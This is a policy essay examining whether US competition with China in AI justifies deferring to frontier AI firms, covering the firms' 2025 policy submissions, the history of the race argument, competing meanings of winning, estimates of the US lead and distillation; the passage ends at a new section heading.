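# Does Competition with China Justify Deferring to Frontier AI Firms on Policy?

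## What the firms ask for and how the argument from rivalry runs

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI). The argument from rivalry, which has become standard in Washington, holds that because the two countries compete in AI, the US government should give its leading AI firms what they ask for.

Frontier AI firms develop the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025) reports that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI lead on almost all assessments of general capability. Meta, the owner of Facebook, also builds such models. Nvidia designs the chips that much of the industry depends on, and its interests differ enough from its customers' that it needs separate treatment.

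A policy request is a specific act or omission that a firm asks of government. Most requests from frontier AI firms fall under one of these heads:

- Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. A federal floor lets stricter state laws stand; a ceiling does not.
- Liability protection, which limits what a firm owes when its models cause harm or when it breaks a state rule.
- Copyright exceptions, so that firms can train models on protected works without permission.
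- Support for energy and data centres, through money or faster permits.
- Government purchasing of the firms' products.
- Export rules, which settle who abroad may buy American chips and models.

### OpenAI's submission of March 2025

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what a new AI Action Plan should contain. It received 8,755 comments, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). OpenAI's fifteen-page submission (2025) is the best single example of the argument from rivalry, because it includes every kind of request listed above and ties all of them to China.

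In the covering letter, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, wrote that America leads in AI but that its lead "is not wide and is narrowing". His evidence was R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that January. He granted that R1 was at best on par with several American models. So he was referring to the lead between publicly released models, and he did not estimate it in months.

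OpenAI counted 781 AI-related bills introduced in the states that year. It proposed a voluntary partnership in which firms would give the federal government information about their models and access to them. In return, participating firms would get liability protection, including relief from state rules on the security of frontier models. The proposal would therefore limit state regulation without setting any binding federal rule. OpenAI ties this to competition with China through what it calls regulatory arbitrage. It argues that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones, so American firms bear compliance costs that Chinese firms avoid, and the gap between them closes. The argument is coherent, but the size of the effect depends on what compliance would cost a company like OpenAI, and OpenAI offers no estimate.

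The copyright request concerns fair use, the American legal doctrine that permits some uses of a work without the owner's consent. OpenAI wanted government to keep AI training within that doctrine, to weigh in on pending lawsuits where it saw basic principles at risk, and to stop other countries from imposing stricter rules on American firms. It wrote that if Chinese developers have unfettered access to data and American companies lack fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". But OpenAI also supposed that Chinese developers probably have all the same data already. Its argument is therefore that enforcing copyright at home would set American labs back considerably without hindering China. OpenAI did not discuss the possibility that American firms could pay for licences and carry on.

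For energy and data centres, OpenAI asked for measures ranging from tax credits, loans and government guarantees to a transmission programme as ambitious as the interstate highway act of 1956. It also suggested special economic zones where a national security waiver could exempt projects from environmental review. OpenAI argued that hundreds of billions of dollars are waiting to be invested in AI infrastructure, and that if the United States does not move fast, the money will go to projects that the Chinese Communist Party backs. It gave no evidence that the money would go to those projects.

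The firms' requests on government purchasing have the weakest link to China. OpenAI says federal security approval for cloud software takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the commercial sector. It wanted a faster path, temporary waivers and quicker clearances for work on classified projects. Lehane mentions Beijing's targets for AI in its own administration and military in his letter, but the detailed purchasing proposals contain no mention of China, and most would make about as much sense if China had no AI industry.

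On exports, OpenAI proposed changes to the "diffusion rule", a January 2025 Commerce Department regulation that sorted countries into three tiers by how freely they could buy advanced American chips. OpenAI wanted many more countries in the top tier, no caps on computing power for those countries, and strict controls on China. Its aim was to get as much of the world as possible building on American systems before Chinese ones arrived. OpenAI described this goal in sales terms, with a "Total Addressable Market" of the entire world except China and its few allies.

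OpenAI did not estimate anywhere in the fifteen pages how much of the American lead any of these measures would save. It described the rivalry and said what it wanted, but mostly asserted the connection between the two without supporting it.

### What the other firms asked for

Anthropic also argued from the rivalry with China but reached different conclusions. In a submission sent a week before OpenAI's, Anthropic (2025) predicted that AI systems matching Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines could appear as soon as late 2026 or 2027. Its leading request was for federal capacity to test such models for national security risks. It added that the law should require developers, including Anthropic, to run the tests if evidence shows critical risks. It also asked for tighter chip controls, better defences against the theft of models, and 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027.

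Rivalry with China does little by itself to settle how much oversight AI firms need, since OpenAI and Anthropic drew opposite conclusions from the same Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI took R1 as a sign that the US lead was shrinking, and went on to argue for relief from state rules. Anthropic reported that R1 had answered most of its test questions about biological weapons, even when the questioner's malicious intent was plain, and concluded that the government needed to be able to examine both foreign and domestic models quickly.

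Google put less emphasis on China. Its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology Policy’s Request for Information* (2025) opened with the benefits of AI for health care, science and the economy. Maginative's *Google Pushes for Pro-Innovation AI Policy* contrasts this emphasis on growth with OpenAI's picture of a geopolitical battleground. Many of the two companies' requests were still similar. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, found that Google also wanted preemption of state laws, but could accept federal regulation of specific uses if developers were not held responsible for other people's misuse of their tools. MLex's *Google seeks AI investment, adoption from US government* (2025) reported that Google also argued for fair use.

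Microsoft had not published its full submission when Meyer made the comparison, but its president, Brad Smith, had written a blog post on the diffusion rule. He asked for more countries in the top tier and more money to enforce the requirement that advanced chips go only to data centres the US government certifies as secure.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Preempt, with a voluntary federal partnership | No request in Meyer's comparison | Preempt, with a national framework |
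| Copyright | Keep AI training within fair use | No request in Meyer's comparison | Keep fair use; exempt public data from privacy laws |
| Diffusion rule | Keep it; enlarge the top tier | Keep it; tighten the second tier | Objects to the burden on US cloud companies |
| Energy | Faster permits, plus loans, tax credits and guarantees | Faster permits; 50 gigawatts by 2027 | Faster permits for transmission |
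| Government testing of models | Voluntary | Build federal capacity; require tests if evidence warrants | In-depth testing by a firm's home government only |

The disagreement over the diffusion rule matters most for the question of deference. All the firms invoked American leadership, and Meyer notes that all wanted the rule revised, but Anthropic's revision would have made it harder for most countries to buy chips and OpenAI's would have made it easier. A government that deferred to the firms would still have had to choose which one to follow, and it could hardly have chosen well without a view of its own.

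### How the argument grew

American anxiety about an AI race dates from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Companies began citing the race almost immediately. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, did so before the Senate in 2018. He was testifying about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He told the senators that if they restricted American innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors" who worked under different rules. Many later exchanges followed the same pattern, in which a harm at home prompts talk of regulation and the company responds by pointing to competition with China.

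The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says the theme grew over the next few years from a sporadic talking point into an established position, backed by bodies that brought together government, the military and technology companies. Congress created one of these bodies, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it. In 2021 the commission called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment.

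After ChatGPT was released, the firms briefly asked for rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", but the AI Now Institute notes that fifteen months later he was lobbying against a minor safety provision. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, finds that industry witnesses frequently appealed to hostility between countries, and that several senators then took up the link between unfettered AI development and American values. Rijul Gupta, the head of DeepMedia AI, presented China as a bad example rather than as a competitor, and cautioned senators against regulations like those Beijing had adopted.

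The first large legislative test was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers to run safety checks on their most powerful models before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website urging Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI" (quoted in Transformer). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. OpenAI still cited the bill in its submission six months later as an example of the state rules it wanted relief from.

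By 2025 the argument no longer came only from the companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records that at a Senate hearing that May, both the Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, and the senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, spoke of beating China, and Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* quotes the head of a technology trade group who called a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation "important in the race against China". In 2026 rivalry with China also came up in local planning disputes. Capelouto (2026), in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, describes a theory that Chinese propaganda was partly behind American opposition to data centres, and reports that experts thought it far-fetched. In September 2026, after months in which industry insiders had joined the public in calling for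 slower development, President Trump wanted to keep the American lead over China. Truthout's *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech’s Current Harms* quotes his reason, that "whoever wins AI wins".

*When the Chips Are Down*, a study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, gives the fullest account of who used the argument and for what. One of the four set out much of it in the Transformer article. The study's central finding is that the technology industry used the race with China to advance a range of policies, which varied by company. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, argued for a larger Pentagon AI budget and won large contracts in the same years. Anthropic argued for keeping advanced chips from China, while Nvidia argued that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Andreessen Horowitz and a group that Meta funds used the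 argument against state regulation. OpenAI used it for nearly everything, and started early. According to a New Yorker report that the article cites, Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work). He also said that OpenAI needed billions in public money, and one official came to regard all this as a sales pitch.

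Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in separate work, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). He concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". His claim concerns one strong version of the rivalry, and a person could accept it and still think that China competes hard in other ways.

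This history shows that people with something to gain have often used the argument, and for incompatible ends. They may still have been sincere, and Transformer allows that some are true believers with legitimate concerns. A speaker's interest doesn't make his claim false either, and Zuckerberg may have been right about facial recognition. Transformer discloses that its own main funder, formerly Open Philanthropy, also paid for some of the think tanks that helped shape the Biden administration's chip policy. The history is a reason to check the claims one by one, because the same premise has been used to support both selling chips abroad and withholding them, so neither conclusion can follow from that premise alone.

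### What deference is

Deferring to a firm means giving its judgment weight because it is the firm's, beyond the weight of the reasons and evidence it offers. Suppose a company tells the Commerce Department that a state testing law would delay its next model by three months. Officials defer if they write "three months" into their analysis because the company ought to know, but not if they accept the figure because their own staff checked it against the company's engineering schedules.

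Deference can be reasonable. Most people defer to their doctors, and for good reason. It also comes in degrees, so an official might let a firm's opinion decide a close question but not a clear one. But governments do three other things with firms that look like deference from outside, and a defence of any of them is not a defence of deference.

One way a government can involve firms in policy is to consult them, which doesn't commit it to accepting their views. The White House consulted OpenAI in 2025 when it invited comments, and it also heard from civil liberties groups and news publishers, as Just Security describes.

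Government can also agree with a firm on the merits. When the AI Action Plan came out in July 2025, Anthropic remarked that many of the plan's recommendations reflected what the company had asked for in March. Anthropic's reasons may have persuaded the officials, the officials may already have agreed, or they may simply have taken Anthropic's word. The policy would match the request in all three cases, so comparing the two can't show whether officials deferred. That requires knowing something about how they reached the decision, particularly whether they would have decided the same way if a stranger had given them the same evidence.

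The third is bargaining. Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on technology, and Collins propose a "grand bargain" between the industry and the state. The firms need energy for data centres, talent from abroad and protection against foreign spies. The government needs the firms' help to bring AI into national security work and to keep the technology from undermining democracy. OpenAI's preemption proposal is also a bargain, offering access to models in return for relief from state law. A government can make such a deal while thinking the firms are wrong about almost everything, but it needs its own estimate of what each side is giving up. If it relies on the firms' estimate, it is deferring to them.

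### The six premises

Firms rarely lay the argument from rivalry out in steps. For it to carry a reader from "we compete with China" to "government should do as the firm asks, on the firm's word", it needs something like the following:

1. The rivalry with China in AI has high stakes for American security.
2. The lead of the leading American firms largely decides how that rivalry turns out.
3. The requested measure would protect that lead.
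4. What the firm gains from the measure, the nation gains.
5. That gain outweighs the costs to safety and to the public.
6. Government should accept the firms' judgment on these points.

Premises 1 and 2 are about the world at large and stay the same whatever the firm wants, but premises 3 to 5 have to be assessed separately for each request. Good evidence that slow permits for power lines hold back American AI is not evidence that a state testing law does, even if a firm raises both in the same letter under the same heading about China. A government could consistently grant OpenAI's request for faster power line permits and refuse its request for preemption of state laws.

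If officials could establish the first five premises for themselves, they would have a case for granting the request on its merits and would not need to defer to anyone. Premise 6 adds deference for cases where the evidence is insufficient. For example, OpenAI asserts that state laws endanger the American lead but does not say how large the danger is. Officials who defer to the firm accept its judgment in place of the missing evidence.

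That works only if the judgment deserves trust, which depends partly on whether the firm's interest aligns with the country's on the matter at hand. Premise 4 asserts that it does. Officials who accept this premise because the firm says so are reasoning in a circle, so at least this premise needs support from a source other than the firm.

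## What it would mean to win or lose to China in AI

The first two premises of the argument from rivalry are that the competition with China has high stakes and that the American firms' lead largely decides the outcome. Both depend on what counts as winning, which President Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" does not define. People in Washington and Beijing mean at least four different things by it, and a policy that helps achieve one can make another harder to achieve.

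### Four meanings of winning

On the most dramatic view, the winner is the country that first builds AI so capable that its rivals can never catch up. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a version of this case in June 2024. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* recounts that he wanted the United States to compete fiercely for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and then to oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. That same year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Because people who hold this view see little value in coming second, they will want to keep advanced chips out of China, guard models against theft and push the best American laboratories to advance as fast as possible.

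The Pentagon's concern is a military edge. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered AI into a variety of military systems, arguing that "speed wins", according to *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, a May 2026 Lawfare essay by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson. Such an edge can be won and lost, and it depends more on what soldiers have in the field than on the models a laboratory has. Seeking it is a reason to speed up military purchasing and rigorously test the systems the military buys, but it has little bearing on who is liable when a chatbot gives a customer bad advice.

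David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who both advised the Trump White House on AI, have measured winning by world market share. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan similarly states, "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards." On this view, the United States should sell its chips and models to as many countries as it can and worry when developers in Japan or Africa build on free Chinese models instead.

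The Chinese government's main priority in AI is using it widely at home. A country that wants this needs cheap models, plenty of electricity, and factories and hospitals whose staff know how to use the technology. It doesn't particularly need to have invented the best model, or to own it.

These aims conflict in practice. Selling an Nvidia chip to a Chinese laboratory adds to American market share but also helps the laboratory train a rival model. Airbnb's chief executive has said that the company's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. America lost market share in that case, but it gained in domestic use of AI because an American company got good models for very little money.

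Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the competition with China, tries to combine several of these aims by describing four fronts: the most capable models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability while the economy changes. Anthropic ranks the models first because it expects them to drive the rest, but concedes that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster and selling them cheaply. So although Anthropic wants a much larger lead, it does not hold that the lead alone would decide the competition.

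### What China says it wants

In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his testimony to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, Chan (2026) says that Chinese policymakers treat AI as a general-purpose technology that can improve many industries at once, and are not aiming at AGI. The national AI Plus programme aims to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, scientific research, education and government services. The latest five-year plan gives high priority to robots and other AI that acts in the physical world, where China's factories and electronics suppliers are an advantage. The Chinese effort that Chan likens to the Manhattan Project is meant to build a chip industry that can do without foreign suppliers.

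The budgets fit this account. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Still, Chan attributes China's priorities partly to its shortage of chips and capital. If China could get enough chips, its government might no longer prefer efficient models and factory robots.

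Whatever Chinese officials' priorities are, DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI. China's armed forces also want AI as much as America's do. Anthropic reports that they already buy commercial systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, counters that the companies building China's best models are civilian, with little or no link to the military. Both may be right, because DeepSeek publishes its model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, and an army can download them without DeepSeek's help.

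This evidence bears on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that American actors largely invented the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence, which his chapter's title calls "the most dangerous fiction". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds the claim plausible, since neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China does not publicly talk or act as if it were trying to get there first. However, a government with a secret programme would look much the same from outside. The claim may also become outdated if Washington spends and legislates as though a race were on, because Beijing may take that as a threat and join in. Arbel and Tokson call the race idea a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it.

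Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, a Chinese laboratory might build something very dangerous or very useful before an American one does. That could happen without a plan from the Chinese government.

### Why a lead might be decisive

Anthropic's paper describes two versions of 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, American AI runs much of the world economy, and democracies have time to write the rules. In the other, Chinese models trail by only a few months, China puts them to work faster, and cheap Chinese data centres spread through poorer countries. Anthropic expects a continuing contest rather than a race with a finish line. But it thinks 2026 is probably the "breakaway opportunity" for American AI, which comes close to Aschenbrenner's view.

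The strongest reason to expect a lasting lead is that AI can help to build better AI. If it does so well enough, each generation of models speeds up work on the next, and the country that starts first gains the most. A small lead would then grow into a large one. Suppose, for illustration, that some useful measure of capability quadruples every year and that China follows the American path six months behind. American systems are then always twice as capable as Chinese ones. If AI systems that do research raise the pace to sixteenfold a year, the same six-month lead makes American systems four times as capable, and at 256-fold a year, sixteen times as capable.

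That would be an enormous advantage, but not yet a permanent one, because China would still reach every American capability half a year later. The lead would last only if the gap in months grew, for instance because China lacked the chips to run the same loop at the same speed, or if the United States used its months of superiority to stop China.

Anthropic argues that a lead in chips compounds into a lead in ideas, because researchers need computing power to run the experiments through which they find better methods. Arbel and Tokson doubt that the lead would compound so fast. They argue that returns usually diminish as a technology matures, and that each further step in current AI performance takes a multiple of the previous computing power. They expect the final limits to be hardware, industrial capacity and electricity, where China may be stronger. Their point about electricity is good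 but overstated. They write that China added more generating capacity in 2024 than the entire American grid has, but by Chan's figures that took four years. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, adds that plentiful power helps China run less efficient chips but can't replace the advanced ones it lacks.

Stopping the follower would be hard because China has nuclear weapons. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. James Fearon, a political scientist whose work *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* discusses, thinks that countermeasures could still defeat such schemes. Arbel and Tokson point out that many of China's nuclear systems are not networked, which leaves hackers little to attack. They also say that "winning" here would mean conquering China, destroying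 its ability to do AI research, or threatening it so severely that it submits permanently. If that is the plan, they argue, the public should be told. Triolo adds that when one side's lead looks likely to become decisive, the other has a reason to strike before it does, and that this is most likely to begin in Taiwan, where the most advanced AI chips are made.

A lead could matter a great deal without being decisive. Anthropic's best example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together on its own. Anthropic released the model to selected partners in April 2026 and reports that Firefox's makers then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Communist Party would have had first use of it against American infrastructure.

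Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He grants this point "some validity" because Chinese rules may require a laboratory to report software vulnerabilities to the state. However, it is unclear who the rules cover and whether officials could handle the volume of reports. He also doubts that AI helps attackers more than defenders.

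Ding's larger objection is to Anthropic's expectation that a military will put a new model's abilities into the field "in weeks, not years". He replies that electricity took decades to change armies, and did so mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. He cites an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up bad AI output, and they had to reorganise their jobs around the machines. An army or an economy would need far longer to reorganise. A reader of the newsletter objected that, apart from one sentence, Ding ignores the chance that AI will improve massively in a short time.

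Ding seems right about tanks and supply lines, but less clearly right about attacks on software, where the Firefox result took about a month. His charge that Anthropic keeps moving the date is weaker than he makes it sound. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would come in 2026 or 2027. The newer paper forecasts that such systems will have arrived by 2028, which is consistent with Amodei's forecast.

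The remaining fear is repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to do the watching and the arresting, and those people can refuse. Anthropic worries that AI will remove this limit. It points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring, and says that China's exports of such tools have helped other autocrats stifle dissent. Ding also takes AI surveillance seriously, but he thinks it is a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to repression around the world. He compares the claim to the old American belief that the internet would bring democracy to China, which also assumed that technology determines politics.

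The danger of repression is real, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the one Anthropic draws. A police state doesn't need the world's best model to read its citizens' messages. A model that is a year or two old may be good enough, so an American lead of 12 to 24 months would delay this use of AI in China but not prevent it. The lead matters more for coercion between states, where the two sides would use their systems directly against each other. An American monopoly would also be dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that it could empower a dictator at home.

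### How large the lead is

People usually give the lead in months, and they nearly always mean the gap between models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single index and compares when American and Chinese models reach the same level. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, has judged individual Chinese models against the American frontier. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) gives CAISI's result for DeepSeek's newest model that April. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports a later Epoch comparison of one Chinese and one American model, and Mozilla's estimate for open-weight models, which anyone may download.

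Other sources compare US and Chinese AI by test scores. Caixin Global (2026) cites a figure from Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports an analysis of LiveBench test scores by Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of Bloomberg.

| Who measured | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
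| Epoch AI | Chinese models against the US frontier on a combined index, since 2023 | 7 months on average; between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI, in Axios | DeepSeek's newest model against leading US systems, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3 against Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open-weight models against the frontier, September 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
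| Stanford, in Caixin Global | Scores of the top US and Chinese models, 2026 report | 2.7 per cent |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Business Times | Scores on LiveBench, October 2026 | 3 per cent |

The figures in months agree fairly well with one another. The percentages, which seem to show near parity, measure differences in benchmark scores rather than time. On LiveBench the best DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model 83.4, and a difference of that size could represent three weeks of work or a year, depending on how hard the last few points are to get. Bloomberg's data show that the gap had narrowed from 15 per cent earlier in the year, but also that only three of the top fifteen models were Chinese.

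Even a gap in months depends on how one counts. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely matches an American one's score exactly. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, describes three ways to estimate the gap. Suppose a Chinese model scores 150 in July, and American models scored 148 the previous December and 153 in February. Counting from the American model just below it gives seven months, which is too long, and counting from the one just above gives five, which is too short. The analyst prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's results and measure the gap between the lines, which would give about six months.

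The measured gap also depends on which models are compared, and a comparison made just after one side's release makes that side look stronger. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which ranked third in the world on one widely used index. Axios wrote that the American lead might have collapsed. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, said the model had overturned the "conventional wisdom" that China lagged by six to eight months. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that newer American models had pushed Kimi K3 down to ninth by mid-September.

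Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Because Chinese models have led among open-weight models, this suggests that the gap between the countries this year has been nearer the short end of Epoch's long-run range. The measure is imperfect, since some Chinese companies now keep their strongest models closed. Tom's Hardware expects the gap to widen again, perhaps to nine months, as Chinese laboratories lose access to rented chips in other Asian countries and to the outputs of American models.

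*Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months. The measurements support his estimate. He used it to warn that overregulation could make America lose its lead, but the size of the lead is not evidence about the effect of regulation.

These numbers exclude models that companies use internally but have not released. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to chosen partners, the public comparison did not include it at first. The American lead in internal models may well be longer than seven months, but outsiders can't confirm that, and they know even less about unreleased Chinese models.

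The long record may be more informative than any single figure. According to Epoch, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have never trailed by more than 14 months. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described the dispute as being about how quickly China is catching up, not whether it is. Qian says instead that evaluations keep showing China behind while people in Washington keep announcing that it is about to catch up. The averages are consistent with China staying close behind the US without overtaking it.

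These estimates also show how ambitious Anthropic's goal is. In the scenario it wants to avoid, Chinese models are a few months behind American ones, which is not far from where they are now. To reach the scenario it prefers, the United States would have to extend its lead from roughly seven months to at least twelve, and preferably to twenty-four.

### How a lead drains away

Chinese laboratories have stayed close because knowledge of AI spreads easily. Arbel and Tokson give several examples. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built smaller versions of its R1 model on Meta's freely available Llama, and Meta then reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had done so well.

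Arbel and Tokson argue that racing ahead can also speed up a competitor, because sometimes a rival needs only to learn that something is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering, and said little about how it worked. Competitors now knew that the approach was effective and put their effort into it, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later.

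Researchers who move from America to China also take knowledge with them, but fewer move than the stories about returning stars suggest. Qian reports that of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

Distillation is the route that has caused the most trouble in 2026. A laboratory opens many accounts with a rival's service, sends in questions that draw out a skill such as programming, saves the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. It never sees the rival's code or weights. It still pays for computing, but it skips much of the trial and error that produced the skill.

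Anthropic says it has documented distillation campaigns by three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns. On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models through "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation.

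Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Anthropic says Chinese AI depends on distillation and on access to American chips through smuggling and data centres abroad. It cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" on which the country's laboratories depend. According to Tom's Hardware, several of those laboratories deny that their gains come from distillation. Chan accepts that the distillation campaigns are serious but says that distillation can improve a model only so far, and that American researchers recognise real innovations in the papers Chinese laboratories publish. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* attributes that model's strength to its maker, Z.ai, being very good at post-training, the stage that turns a general model into a capable assistant.

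The companies making these accusations compete with the companies they accuse, and Ding notes that Anthropic recently paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had pirated half a million books. The three agencies' statement makes the accusations hard to dismiss as marketing. It supports the claim that distillation happens on a large scale, but doesn't show how many months distillation saves. If Tom's Hardware is right that tighter defences and scarcer chips together might widen the gap to nine months, distillation alone saves a few months at most.

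Distillation also creates a conflict between two meanings of winning, protecting a lead and gaining world market share. A laboratory can copy only a model that it can query, so a firm has a reason to protect its lead by keeping its best model private or hiding the model's reasoning. But it can't gain world market share with that model unless it lets people around the world use it.

Some kinds of knowledge hardly leak. Arbel and Tokson themselves name stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on advanced chips, as fields where leads have lasted for decades. Those leads rest on huge investment and manufacturing skill that nobody can copy from a paper. Chinese chipmakers can't buy EUV machines, so they use older ones and print each layer in several passes, which spoils more chips and raises the cost of the good ones. Anthropic cites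 an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produces 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

China is making progress from this low base. Chan reports that Chinese chips took nearly 41 per cent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, while Nvidia held 90 per cent or more before 2023. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the lithography machine that China can't buy, though commercial use is probably years away.

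Anthropic and its critics disagree mainly about whether AI depends more on ideas, which spread between the United States and China in months, or on chipmaking skill, which takes decades to build. Arbel and Tokson think that o1 shifted the contest toward clever methods, which Chinese laboratories can develop themselves. Anthropic answers that finding such methods takes computing power, and more of it every year. If Anthropic is right, the durable part of the American advantage lies less with the frontier AI firms than with their suppliers: Nvidia, but also TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands. The premise that the top AI firms' lead decides the rivalry would then be only indirectly true, because that lead would depend on the suppliers.

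Being first offers even less protection in commerce. People stay on a social network because their friends are there, but AI models have few such network effects, and customers switch when another model is cheaper or better. A Google engineer made this point in an internal memo titled "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI". Arbel and Tokson admit that there are strong arguments on both sides and that lasting advantages may yet emerge. Habits and contracts can keep customers from switching, and Anthropic hopes that American infrastructure, once in place, will be hard to replace. But a country that captures the world market by having the best model has little assurance of still holding it a few months later.

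### How much of a lead would be enough

On a visit to Washington, Qian kept hearing that the United States should first get further ahead, so that it would have room to slow down. She asked how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Amodei, who supports slowing the pace of development, wrote in September 2026 that the lead should be "as large as possible".

How much a lead over China matters depends on what winning means. If self-improving AI is close and chips will determine how fast it improves, every month of lead may be valuable, and Anthropic's target of one to two years is at least a considered guess. For a military edge, the value of a lead depends on how long an army takes to put a new model to use. A seven-month lead matters a lot if that takes weeks, as Anthropic expects, and very little if it takes a decade, as Ding expects. For market share and domestic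 use, price and reliability may matter more than a lead of any length.

If the goal is a lead over China that is "as large as possible," officials have no clear point at which to stop granting firms' requests, because any request that might add a week to the lead would serve the goal. To judge whether an extra week is worth what a firm asks in return, officials first have to decide which contest they are trying to win.

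## Whether the requested measures would change who leads

However officials define the contest, a measure helps the United States win it only if the American position would be worse without the measure. To test premise 3, an official has to estimate how many more months of lead the United States would have if the government granted the request than if it refused. OpenAI supplied no such estimate, but there is enough evidence for a rough one, and it differs greatly among state AI laws, copyright and electricity.

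### State AI laws

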